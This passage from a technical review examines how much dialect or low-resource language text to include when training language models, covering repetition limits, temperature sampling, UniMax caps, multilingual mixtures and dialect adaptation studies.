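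Small errors in the scores affect the floor much more than the forecast for 1,200 texts. If the middle score were 34.5% or 35.5% instead of 35%, the forecast would only move between 30.9% and 29.3%, but the floor would move between about 30% and 20%. With 400 test texts, chance typically shifts a score by more than two points, so the forecast for 1,200 texts is also approximate. Alloula and colleagues also found power-law fits unstable, so they used straight lines.

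It therefore makes sense to use the pilot to plan only the next batch of data, not the whole budget. *Slice Tuner* (2020) automates this by estimating a learning curve for each group. It updates the curves as data arrives, partly because data from one group can change the model's loss on another.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out that any such forecast assumes new data will resemble the old. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) show what can happen when the new data differ. They took 1,000 patient records from one American hospital, added 1,000 from another and measured accuracy at the first, repeating this across 12 hospitals. Raising an ethnic group's share of the records was not significantly related to accuracy on that group. For Black patients, the best additions raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and the worst lowered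 it by 4.1.

A score for how similar two hospitals' patients were didn't predict the gains either. The predictor that worked was whether the new records brought the model's average prediction for a group closer to the true average. But a developer can only check this after training on the new records, and the link is partly arithmetic, because the error rate can never be smaller than the gap between those averages. The lesson for dialects is to run the pilot on the kind of text the developer plans to collect, because a pilot using song lyrics may not predict the value of transcribed conversations.

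The number of people who contribute data also matters. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, trained Mandarin recognisers on 150 minutes of speech and tested them on accents absent from the training data. The share of characters transcribed incorrectly fell from 60.3% with 5 speakers to 39.9% with 15. Adding accents without adding speakers made little difference. If the dialect texts in a pilot come from many more writers than the extra standard texts, an improvement that seems to come from the dialect could be due to the variety of writers.

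Developers should measure the pilot's errors on the actual task as well as its loss. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech recognisers on five Chinese dialects. In some runs, recognition errors rose sharply within the first few updates and then fell again, but the loss barely reflected how severe the problem was. A developer who stopped during such a spike could wrongly conclude that dialect data does harm.

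A small pilot dataset can be enough when the early gains are large. In *DialectLLM* (2026), a language model's accuracy at completing dialect conversations rose from 47% when trained on 1.2% of the training pool to 93% when trained on 10%. The same generator produced the training and test conversations, so gains on real speakers' text could be smaller.

If a fine-tuning pilot finds that more data from a group doesn't help that group, the result is weaker evidence about pretraining than about fine-tuning. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch, loss was up to ten times as sensitive to the groups' shares of the training data as when they retrained only the last layer. A developer choosing a pretraining mix would learn more from training several small models from scratch than from a fine-tuning pilot.

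## What happens when scarce text is repeated?

Training on a text a second time is nearly as useful as training on the same amount of new text. Later passes are worth less, and after three to twenty or more passes, further repeats start to make the model worse at new text of the same kind. When a dialect has very little text, this limit can determine its share of pretraining, regardless of what share would be best for fairness or average accuracy.

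The number of passes through the dialect text is the dialect's share of training times the total number of training tokens, divided by the number of distinct dialect tokens. Suppose a developer plans to train on 100 billion tokens and has 100 million in the dialect, which is 0.1% of the total. A 5% share means 5 billion dialect tokens, so the model goes through the same text 50 times. An equal share of 50% would take 500 passes. Training on 200 billion tokens instead would double the passes, so a 5% share would take 100.

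### Weighting instead of repeating

The developer could instead train on the dialect text once and multiply its loss by 50. But the equivalence that Li and colleagues proved doesn't hold for small batches, and the extra noise from weighting is much worse for a dialect this rare.

If texts were sampled at their natural shares, about 60% of batches of 512 texts would contain no dialect text, and each dialect text in the rest would count 50 times. Sampling the dialect more often instead puts about 26 dialect texts in a typical batch, each with a normal weight.

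The noise from weighting and repeated drawing can be compared using the average squared gradient. If texts from both groups produce gradients of similar size, this average under weighting, relative to 1 under repeated drawing, equals each group's squared target share divided by its natural share, summed over the two groups. Raising a dialect from 10% to 50% gives 2.78, the same factor by which weighting reduced the effective sample size earlier. Raising one from 0.1% gives 3.4 for a target of 5% and 250 for a target of 50%, so weighting is least practical for the rarest dialects.

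The translation tests by Li and colleagues fit this pattern. As they raised the temperature from 2 to 5, oversampling beat weighting by a wider margin, but the risk of overfitting also grew. When they paired 40 million French sentence pairs with 600,000 Romanian ones, the model overfit Romanian at temperatures of 3 and 5 before it had finished learning French. Stopping early would have avoided the overfitting but left French undertrained.

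### Oversampling first, natural shares later

The proposed solution, Cooldown, oversamples small languages heavily at first and then stops. In the main translation test, the sampling temperature was 5 for the first 30,000 training steps and 1, which samples languages at their natural shares, for the next 30,000. The model translated from English into languages with between 76,000 and 1 million sentence pairs.

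Li and colleagues report that Cooldown raised BLEU scores by 3.1 points for low-resource languages (those with little training text) and lowered them by 0.2 for high-resource ones, compared with using natural shares throughout. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The low-resource gain may be somewhat smaller, since it comes to about 2.9 points when calculated from the individual scores for the four smallest languages and 2.0 when calculated from the average printed beside them.

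The second stage mattered for Uyghur, the smallest language. Oversampling at a constant temperature of 5 lowered its score to 9.4, from 10.8 with natural shares, while Cooldown raised it to 11.0. Kazakh had only slightly more text but did best with nearly equal shares throughout, so a developer can't tell from the size of a corpus when oversampling will hurt a language.

Cooldown also worked for ordinary language modelling. Loss on new Swahili text was 4.09 with natural shares, 3.12 with a constant temperature of 5 and 2.94 with Cooldown. In a separate translation test, reversing the order to put natural shares first gave worse results on the small language. Lowering the temperature in many small steps did worse than a single switch.

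The schedule moves the repeats to the start of training but doesn't limit them. With only two groups, a temperature of 5 raises a 0.1% dialect to about 20% of the training mix, so half a run at that temperature still makes 100 passes over the dialect text. To keep the total near ten, the developer would have to start the dialect at about 2% of the mix.

### How many passes help

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much new text would give the same improvement as repeated text. They trained small models on web text, repeating the whole corpus. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of all the repeats fell to half after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per model parameter, and after about ten passes when it used 300.

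A scarce corpus can usefully be repeated more times when the rest of the training text is new. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs, many of which mixed a small amount of German, French or Swahili with plentiful English. The number of passes over the scarce text that gave the lowest loss on that language rose with training length and reached 15 to 20.

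One of their settings closely matches the example above. A model with 539 million parameters was trained on about 54 billion tokens, but only 50 million distinct tokens of German were available, equal to 0.09% of the budget. The best share for German was 1.9%, or about 20 passes over that text. This suggests that a share of 5% would be too high for a dialect this scarce, even if the developer cared only about the dialect.

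Their scaling formula shows how the benefit runs out. It treats r passes through a corpus as equivalent to this many passes' worth of new text:

1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))

The constant k, estimated from training runs, sets how quickly repeats lose value. If k were 10, 20 passes over a corpus would be worth 9.5 corpora of new text, and 50 passes would be worth 10.9. The last 30 passes would add little but use 3% of the training budget in the example.

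*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) found lower limits. The researchers repeated text from one domain between one and seven times and filled the rest of the budget with new web text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Loss on new text from the domain was lowest after five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text.

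The best number of passes had a correlation of −0.944 with the lowest loss the model reached on the domain, so it was lower for harder text. Its correlation was weaker with model size (0.4) and almost zero with the amount of distinct text (0.018). But the repeated domain's distinct text always made up between 2.5% and 10% of the training budget. At 10%, five passes fill half of training and displace a lot of new text. The much smaller corpora that Sedova and colleagues used displaced less, which may be why those corpora could be repeated more times.

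The timing of repeats also matters. Developers often reduce the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, as training goes on. Li, Gu and colleagues found that the earlier this reduction began, the fewer times text could be repeated before it harmed the model's performance, possibly because the model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low. That would favour putting most repeats early, as Cooldown does.

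The repeats should still be spread out within that period. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each block of text several times in a row, loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the model made full passes through the corpus. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed loss by less than 0.01.

### Who pays for too much repetition

The harm from repeating text falls mostly on the repeated group. Li, Gu and colleagues replaced new mathematics text with repeats while keeping mathematics' share of training fixed, and loss on news and scientific papers barely changed. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixed repeated code or scientific papers with new web text. Loss on web text rose only when the repeated material made up at least half of the training data.

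This may not hold when text is repeated very many times. Chung and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times did as much harm as halving the size of the model.

Jha and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated text than ordinary dense models do. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. It therefore uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token. This design has become common in large language models because it saves computation.

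They compared dense and mixture-of-experts models that used the same number of parameters per token. At the smallest size, 80 million parameters per token, repetition clearly hurt the mixture-of-experts models from four passes over the text and the dense models from about eight. The mixture-of-experts models did better when all the training text was new, but fell behind by 32 passes. In one comparison, average loss on unseen text rose from 4.81 to 5.48 for the dense model and from 4.46 to 6.32 for the mixture-of-experts model. These tests repeated the whole corpus, so the exact limits may not apply to a small dialect corpus mixed with new text.

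One likely reason is that the router's choices settle early, so each expert keeps training on the same small part of an already small corpus. The total number of parameters predicted the damage better than the number of active parameters. Dropout reduced the damage, and with enough of it the mixtures beat dense models even at 64 passes. But strong dropout made models worse when there was little repetition.

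In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that repeated text stayed useful for longer with sparse training, which leaves out many of a network's connections. Using only part of a network therefore isn't harmful in itself. This finding is compatible with the result for mixtures if the problem is having too many parameters for the amount of distinct text, since mixtures add parameters and sparse training removes them.

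### A prediction for dialect text

The August result implies that it may be best to repeat dialect text fewer times than standard text, because pretrained models predicted African American English less well in Elle's tests. If dialect behaves like the harder domains that Li, Gu and colleagues tested, the best number of passes would be closer to the three or four for medical text than to the five or six for mathematics.

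They offer a theoretical reason. In their simplified model, each pass improves the fit to real patterns in the text but also to random noise. More noise never raises the best number of passes and can lower it. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports something similar for individual tokens. Thirty passes over a small mathematics corpus gave much better accuracy than one, but continued repetition mainly improved performance on tokens that were already easy to predict and worsened it on hard ones.

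The prediction is weak, though, because high loss can come from either noise or unfamiliar patterns. Repeating noise, such as inconsistent spelling and transcription errors, does harm, but repeating consistent, unfamiliar grammar should help because the model can learn it. African American English has consistent grammar, and Elle measured loss in models that had probably seen little of it. The correlation of −0.944, by contrast, uses loss measured after the model had trained on the domain, when it had already learned many of the patterns. That correlation also comes from only four domains, however many settings the researchers tried in each.

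Other experiments differ on which text suffers most. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven kinds of text, and heavy repetition hurt performance more on the more predictable kinds, as measured by word-piece frequencies. Performance on code suffered most, while loss on books hadn't started to rise by 16 passes. Jha and colleagues found nearly the same pattern for web text, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

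Dialect text may also tolerate more repetition. In the mixtures that Jha and colleagues tested, new web text reduced the harm from repeating scientific papers but not from repeating code. They suggest that new text helps more when it resembles the repeated text. A dialect shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the standard variety, so new text in the standard variety could reduce the harm from repeating dialect text.

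None of these experiments repeated dialect text in training, so the prediction is untested. A developer could test it by training small models on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes of the dialect text, with the same number of tokens per parameter as the planned model. Li, Gu and colleagues found that when this ratio was kept the same, a number of passes that was safe for a small model was also safe for a larger one. The test texts should come from writers who are not in the training data, because otherwise the model could score well by memorising individual writers' habits.

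### Caps on repetition

UniMax, which Chung and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides the training budget as equally as possible among languages without using any language's text more than a set number of times. It starts with the language that has the least text and calculates an equal share of the budget. If that share would exceed the cap, the language gets only the capped amount. The method then divides the remaining budget equally among the other languages and moves on to the next smallest.

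The table applies this to a budget of 100 billion tokens, with 0.1 billion distinct tokens in dialect A, 2 billion in dialect B and 200 billion in the standard variety.

| Method | Dialect A: share (passes) | Dialect B: share (passes) | Standard variety: share (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 0.05% (0.5) | 1% (0.5) | 99% (0.5) |
| Temperature of 3.33 | 7.6% (76) | 18.6% (9.3) | 73.9% (0.4) |
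| Equal shares | 33.3% (333) | 33.3% (17) | 33.3% (0.2) |
| UniMax, cap of 5 | 0.5% (5) | 10% (5) | 89.5% (0.4) |

A temperature that looks moderate for dialect B can be extreme for dialect A. With the settings used for mT5, a temperature of 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, training made more than 100 passes over the text in the smallest real languages.

In the tests by Chung and colleagues, overfitting from repeated text was easy to miss in small or short runs. On Yoruba, the smallest language, the smallest of three models did not overfit at first, the middle one overfitted slightly and the largest overfitted clearly. The smallest model also overfitted when they trained it for longer. UniMax avoided this and gave better average results on a multilingual question-answering test. It also did better on Swahili than the temperature of 3.33, despite showing the model less Swahili.

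The exact cap mattered little in their tests. Models trained with caps of 1, 5 and 10 passes scored 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8 on the question-answering test. But in a long run, a cap of 1 would leave a very small language with only a tiny share of the training text. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used a cap of 6. Chung and colleagues also warn that repetition makes a model more likely to memorise private content, which is a particular concern if the dialect text comes from interviews with a few people.

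A single cap on repetition may not suit several scarce dialects. Sedova and colleagues mixed limited amounts of Wikipedia and scientific papers with plentiful web text. Giving the two scarce sources equal shares led to lower average loss when there was more of both, but shares proportional to size did better when both were very scarce. Setting the number of passes separately, at 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, which had five times as much text, did better than the best proportional mix they found. The resulting shares were far from equal and match what a temperature of about 1.8 would give these two sources.

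### When the cap leaves the dialect short

With a cap of 5 passes, the 100 million dialect tokens in the example can make up at most 0.5% of training. Reaching 5% would take another 4.5 billion tokens from other sources.

One way to get more text is to relax the filter that selects it. When high-quality web pages were scarce, Sedova and colleagues got a loss of 2.80 from the top 1% of pages and a better loss, 2.33, from the rest of the top 10%. For dialects, a looser filter helps only if the additional text is genuine, and much of what classifiers flag as African American English is not.

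The developer can also accept the lower share and rely on related text. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) studied models trained on limited Arabic text and found that adding English helped more than tuning the training settings. For a dialect, the obvious related text is the standard variety, which pretraining data already includes in large amounts.

Another option is to vary the repeats. Chai and Xiong randomly changed how the tokeniser split words on each pass, so the same text produced different tokens. This lowered loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 passes but raised it by 0.010 at 4, so it is worth trying only when heavy repetition is unavoidable.

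When repetition stops helping and new writing or recordings are too expensive, the remaining substitute is synthetic text. Developers already use models to write new training text or rephrase web pages when good text is scarce. A model or a set of rules could similarly rewrite standard text into a dialect, which would supply new subjects and sentences. However, Dunlap and McCoy found misused grammar and stereotypes in generated African American English, and synthetic training text would repeat such mistakes across billions of tokens. Experiments on adapting models to dialects address the separate question of whether training on such text improves a model's handling of real dialect.

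## What do mixed-language and mixed-dialect training runs show?

When developers train one model on many languages, mildly oversampling the small ones usually helps them and does little harm to the large ones. Stronger oversampling has given conflicting results. Two sets of text models got worse at English, while a speech recogniser improved on both large and small languages. The results differ partly because only some of the training runs reduced the amount of data in the largest language.

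Mixed-language and mixed-dialect training runs are the largest body of evidence on oversampling in language models. They also show the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model tends to get worse at the languages it already covers when its developers add more. The usual explanation is that all the languages have to share a fixed number of parameters.

### English's share of a fixed budget

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, they divided 100 billion tokens between English and 29 other languages, and raised English's share in steps from 0% to 100%. The average loss on the other languages barely changed until English reached about 40%, and then began to rise. At 40%, the German data had shrunk from 6.6 billion tokens to 4.0 billion,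 and the Swahili data from 1.1 billion to 0.7 billion.

The same curve shows that oversampling can achieve little once the other languages have enough text. Cutting English from 40% to 20% of training tokens would give the other languages a third more, but their average loss would hardly improve, and the model would get worse at English.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until the total reached 225 billion. Performance in the other languages was about the same whether English made up 60% of the data or much less. The amount of text in those languages therefore mattered more than their share. Both results are averages over 29 languages, though, so one small language could have done much worse without noticeably changing the average.

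Related text helped most when a language had little of its own. For a group of mostly Slavic languages, English and Russian worked equally well as the dominant language when its share of the data was no more than half. When that share rose above about 60%, leaving little text in the smaller languages, Russian worked slightly better. A mixture of English and Russian gave the lowest loss overall.

### Flatter shares for the other languages

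Foroutan and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with English fixed at 40 billion. They divided the other 60 billion among the 25 to 400 largest other languages in a web corpus, once with natural shares and once with a temperature of 3.3. The table gives the results for English and the number of tokens that went to the 25 largest other languages.

| Other languages | Tokens for the 25 largest, natural / T = 3.3 (billions) | English loss, natural / T = 3.3 | English benchmark score, natural / T = 3.3 (%) |
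|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 / 60 | 2.678 / 2.675 | 50.1 / 43.2 |
| 50 | 56 / 40 | 2.678 / 2.681 | 49.4 / 43.8 |
| 100 | 55 / 31 | 2.682 / 2.687 | 49.3 / 43.8 |
| 200 | 55 / 25 | 2.680 / 2.696 | 49.1 / 42.4 |
| 400 | 55 / 22 | 2.678 / 2.707 | 49.6 / 42.1 |

When languages kept their natural shares of the training data, going from 25 languages to 400 did not measurably harm performance in English. The researchers conclude that the number of languages does not cause the curse of multilinguality. But the added languages received so little text that they could hardly have done harm. The 25 largest languages kept 55 of the 60 billion tokens, and the 200 rarest shared roughly 10 million.

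The flatter mix gave the 200 rarest languages about 7.6 billion tokens. With 400 languages, its English benchmark score was 42.1%, compared with 49.6% for natural shares, even though English had the same 40 billion tokens in both. The researchers offer two reasons for the lower score. Flatter sampling cuts the share of related languages with plenty of text, such as German and French, which help with English. It also adds more text from very small languages, which tends to be noisier.

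Neither reason explains most of the gap. It was already 6.9 points with 25 languages, before any of the rare ones were added, and English loss was then slightly lower with flatter sampling. On one benchmark, which tests choosing the right ending to a short story, the scores were 75.1% and 63.6%. A drop that large without a rise in loss suggests some other difference between the two series, perhaps in training or evaluation.

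The flatter series gives a more reliable estimate of how adding rare languages affects English than the 7.5-point gap does. From 25 languages to 400, English loss rose by 0.032 and the benchmark score fell by 1.1 points, which is within the reported margin of error of about 1.9 points. Loss rose more in the other large languages, by up to about 0.1, because the training data included less of their text. The increase was smaller when the researchers kept the token counts for those languages constant.

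Some separate evidence suggests that English benefits from training data in other large languages. In one study, researchers trained models without any English and raised the share of 1,789 small languages in the data from 6% to 33%. Loss on English rose with that share. English performance was most strongly correlated with the shares of Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages, but those shares all fell together as the small languages' share rose, so the correlations can't separate the effect of relatedness to English from that of text quality. The correlation was also stronger for Slavic languages than for Germanic ones, which relatedness alone would not predict, since English is Germanic.

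### When the largest language gives up text

Gamayun's developers tested oversampling for their 12-language model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and decided against it. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares four ways of sampling languages from Wikipedia, each with nearly 50 billion training tokens. English had no protected share in these runs. The table shows perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

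| Sampling | English | Russian | German | Arabic | Bulgarian | Lowest-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 7.37 | 5.68 | 7.77 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| T = 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 7.82 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| T = 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 8.34 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, cap of 6 passes | 8.68 | 6.14 | 8.72 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

The first step towards equal shares, to a temperature of 1.43, lowered perplexity by 8% for the lowest-resource language and raised it by only 1.4% for English. Raising the temperature to 3.33 lowered the lowest-resource language's perplexity by another 9% but raised English's by another 13%. The scaling formula of Rolf and colleagues predicts this pattern.

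The developers kept natural shares because they cared most about English and Russian. A developer who cared equally about all the languages would have had good reason to choose 1.43 from the same table.

UniMax gave the worst results for English here and no gain for the lowest-resource language. Wikipedia is small, so sampling languages in their natural proportions had probably already repeated each one several times. A cap of six passes through each language's data would then have left little room to sample the small languages more.

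The team also trained models on English plus varying amounts of either Russian or Chinese from the same web corpus. More Russian steadily improved the model's Russian, but beyond a certain point, more Chinese barely improved the model's Chinese and kept making its English worse. The team blames the quality of the Chinese text, although Chinese is also less closely related to English than Russian is.

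The final model's data mix changed partway through training, from about 37% English to about 70%. The model caught up on English benchmarks with one trained on over 70% English throughout, and stayed ahead of it on multilingual benchmarks. But lower-quality web text also fell from 64% of the data to 16% at the switch, so the gain may be due as much to better text late in training as to the order of the languages. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages, the order made no difference to the final loss on most languages.

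### How much capacity added languages need

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated the cost of each added language from a set of 774 training runs, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the loss on a language:

loss = floor + A × K^0.11 / Nᵅ + B × K^−0.04 / Dᵝ

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the language being measured. The other letters are constants. The middle term grows with K, so adding languages has the same effect as making the model smaller. The last term shrinks slightly with K because the model can learn a little about each language from the others and needs less text in that language.

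To go from 10 languages to 40 without raising the loss, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many total training tokens. Each language would then have 32% less text than before. By the same formula, going from one language to two requires a model about 18% larger and about 66% more text.

These figures assume that every language gets an equal share and that no text repeats. The first assumption helps explain why Foroutan and colleagues saw no curse with natural shares. In the formula, K counts languages the model has to learn properly, and most of their 400 languages had too little text for that. The second assumption makes the formula too optimistic for languages with little text, since a developer would have to repeat that text and risk overfitting.

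Sharing capacity among more languages may harm performance much less in mixture-of-experts models. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, expanded training from 12 languages to 200 and measured how much the loss on the original 12 rose. The rise was 83% smaller in a 32-expert model than in a dense model with the same number of active parameters and the same amount of text per language. Their main experiments used at most 590 million active parameters, so the size of the benefit in large commercial models is uncertain.

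Dag and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer compensates for the added languages until average loss returns to its earlier level. In a representative case, many of the original languages were still worse off, but gains elsewhere offset this in the average.

### Oversampling in speech recognition

The most favourable evidence for equal shares comes from speech recognition. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, built a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and tested seven sampling settings on a one-billion-parameter version. They adjusted two exponents, one for the shares of speech collections and one for the shares of languages within each collection. An exponent of 1 keeps the natural shares, and an exponent of 0 makes them equal.

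The table gives character error rates, which are like word error rates but count characters instead of words. The final models used the setting in the middle column, with an exponent of 0.5 for collections and 0.25 for languages.

| Test speech | Natural shares (% errors) | Chosen setting (% errors) | Equal shares (% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Medium-resource languages | 8.1 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
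| Low-resource languages | 26.4 | 23.1 | 21.1 |
| MMS-lab collection | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Common Voice collection | 21.3 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| Babel collection | 28.7 | 25.4 | 27.6 |
| MLS collection | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Equal shares cut errors for low-resource languages by a fifth, and high-resource languages also improved slightly. The clearest loss was on MLS, where the error rate rose by about a fifth; this collection covers languages that already have plenty of data. On Babel and Common Voice, which have noisier and more varied recordings, equal shares did better than natural shares but worse than the chosen setting.

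Keren and colleagues rejected equal shares because that approach depended too heavily on MMS-lab. This collection dominates averages taken over languages because it covers more than 1,000 of them, but its recordings are very similar. A model trained only on MMS-lab got 43% of characters wrong on Common Voice, even though MMS-lab covers the same languages. A model trained on all the collections got 20% wrong. Oversampling a group can therefore also oversample one kind of recording.

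It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from balancing languages. When the researchers lowered only the language exponent, from 0.75 to 0.25, and held the collection exponent at 0.5, the error rate for low-resource languages fell from 23.8% to 23.1%. Moving all the way from natural to equal shares cut it by more than five percentage points, but that changed both exponents at once.

### A recogniser for Chinese dialects

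In *Dolphin-CN-Dialect*, Meng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used temperature sampling on labelled dialects to train a speech recogniser for Mandarin and 22 Chinese dialects. Mandarin made up most of the data. Sampling at natural shares gave the model little data from the rarer dialects, while equal shares risked overfitting the smallest ones, so they chose an exponent in between. They report a 38% improvement in dialect accuracy over the previous Dolphin model and a loss of about 0.2% on standard Mandarin.

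The result doesn't show what sampling did by itself, because the developers also changed the tokeniser and the training data. They cut the tokeniser's vocabulary from 40,000 tokens to about 18,000 and gave each Chinese character its own token. The earlier Dolphin data covered 38 Eastern languages, while the new model's data concentrates on Chinese and adds public dialect recordings. Any of these changes could have improved dialect accuracy or protected Mandarin.

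Large differences between dialects remained. The larger of the two new models got 2.0% of characters wrong on speech from Tianjin, 9.5% on Wu and 20.7% on Minnan. Wu and Minnan differ from Mandarin much more than Tianjin speech does, and the other recognisers that Meng and colleagues tested also did badly on Minnan. As with Ulster speakers in the Irish experiment, a larger share of the data may not be enough for a model to recognise a distant dialect as accurately as the others.

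### Why the results differ

In the text models, flatter sampling hurt English much more when it reduced English's share of the training tokens. English loss rose by about 0.13 in the Gamayun test, where that share shrank, and by only about 0.03 in Foroutan and colleagues' test, where it was fixed. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but it suggests that a developer who wants more dialect text should first try to make room by cutting other data, and cut the standard variety only if that isn't possible.

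The total budget matters for a similar reason. Once a model has far more text in a language than it needs, reducing that language's share does little harm to performance in it, as happened with the 29 languages while English's share was below about 40%. The Omnilingual data may likewise have had far more recordings of high-resource languages than the model needed. Transcribing speech is also a narrower task than writing text or answering questions, so a recogniser might stop benefiting from more English recordings long before a language model stops learning new facts from English text.

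Another difference is that the text models above were trained from scratch, while the Omnilingual recogniser began with an encoder already trained on millions of hours of untranscribed speech. Oversampling after this pretraining changes the mix of data the model trains on without removing what it learned earlier.

This may be why developers accept equal shares more readily in fine-tuning. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) built a one-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. English had the largest share of the pretraining data, but for fine-tuning they compared three mixtures and chose equal shares, repeating text in the smaller languages.

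In *Polyglot-Lion*, Dang and Ngo (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser on equal numbers of English, Mandarin, Tamil and Malay recordings. Its average error rate was 14.9%, close to the 14.3% of a specialist system six times its size. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal shares, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

The same language shares can work much less well when the text is poor. If the extra text in a small language is mostly advertisements and broken web pages, the small language gains little and the large ones still lose capacity or tokens. The two-language tests with Russian and Chinese are consistent with this, and so is Foroutan and colleagues' concern about very small languages. But text quality can't be the whole explanation, because English also did worse in the Gamayun test on Wikipedia, which is cleaner than most of the web.

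Relatedness also affects how much languages interfere with each other in training. Longpre and colleagues scored whether training on one language helped (positive) or hindered (negative) another. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, and languages in the same family also interfered less. Closely related pairs such as French and Spanish tended to help each other about equally, while in less related pairs the effect could differ greatly between the two directions.

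### From languages to dialects

A dialect usually shares its script and most of its vocabulary and grammar with the standard variety. Based on the measurements above, adding a dialect should take less capacity than adding a language and reduce performance on the standard variety less. Going from one language to two required an 18% larger model and 66% more text, and adding a dialect probably requires much smaller increases.

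The same overlap also limits how much extra dialect text can help. A model that has never seen Swahili can do almost nothing in it, so the first billion tokens make an enormous difference. But a model that has never seen African American English can already follow most of it, and extra text can only help with the part that differs from the English it has seen. The large gains for low-resource languages are therefore a poor guide to how much a dialect would gain.

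Multilingual runs also show little about short messages that could be in either of two dialects, because such ambiguity is rare between separate languages. A few words are generally enough to tell Swahili from English.

The most practical difference between mixing languages and mixing dialects is labelling. Temperature sampling requires a group label for each text. Multilingual web corpora have language labels, and a page in African American English is normally labelled as English. Changing the temperature across 400 languages therefore doesn't change the dialect's share of the English text.

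Balancing languages can reduce the amount of text in a dialect. If a developer cuts English from 60% of the data to 40%, the amount of African American English also falls by a third. At the rate Deas and colleagues found in C4, 40 billion English tokens would include about 28 million in documents flagged as African American English, and perhaps 6 million written by people who speak it.

Even language labels are unreliable where varieties are close. Keren and colleagues commissioned recordings in 206 languages, had speakers check small samples, and found wrong language codes in 20 of the languages. Arabic and Fula, which both have many related varieties, were especially difficult. Meng and colleagues could oversample Chinese dialects because they had recordings with dialect labels, many of them from a commercial data company. Few other dialects have similar labeled recordings.

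## Does adapting a language model to a dialect harm its standard variety?

Extra training on dialect text has made some models worse in the standard variety and others better. In one of the clearest tests, mixing standard text back in restored much of the reading comprehension the model had lost, without reducing its gains in the dialect. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and some of the largest reported gains come from tests that did not measure the standard variety.

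Most of these experiments use continued pretraining, in which a developer keeps training an existing model to predict text, now in the dialect. This takes far less compute than training from scratch. The main risk is forgetting, because the new training can overwrite skills the model doesn't need for the new text.

### Québec French with standard French mixed in

No study appears to have trained a large text model on a range of dialect shares and measured its performance on both varieties at each share. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, came closest. They trained CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters, on 30 million more tokens. In one version, all the new text was Québec French, half formal (books, news and Wikipedia) and half informal (mostly forum posts and comments). In three others, standard French replaced 10%,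 25% or 50% of the Québec French.

| Test | Original model | All Québec French | Half Québec, half standard French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of Québec expressions (score) | 27.5 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Reading comprehension, standard French (score) | 56.2 | 40.8 | 50.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, standard French (score) | 50.4 | 50.8 | about 43 |
| Perplexity on standard French (lower is better) | 8.31 | 9.62 | 8.47 |

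Halving the Québec text to 15 million tokens did not lower the score on Québec expressions. Doubling it to 60 million raised the score by only 0.1 points, so the model had probably learned most of what it could from this mixture within the first 15 million tokens.

The effect on standard French is harder to judge. The average score on four standard tasks stayed about 3 points below the original model's whatever the mix of training text, because reading comprehension recovered while sentiment analysis got worse. Macro-F1, the scoring method, averages a score for each possible answer. A model that always answers "yes" when half the correct answers are "no" gets 33, so the reading comprehension score of 40.8 may mean that the model had started to favour one answer. In line with this, replacing a quarter of the Québec text with a mixture of French and English restored reading comprehension about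 as much as replacing it with French alone (48.0 and 48.1). If the model had been forgetting French in particular, French alone should have worked better.

Matched tests of Québec and standard French expressions allow a fairer comparison of the two varieties. When Khan and colleagues adapted CroissantLLM using only formal Québec text, its score rose by 8.2 points on the Québec expressions and by 2.0 on the standard French ones. On this task, adapting to the dialect did not harm the standard variety.

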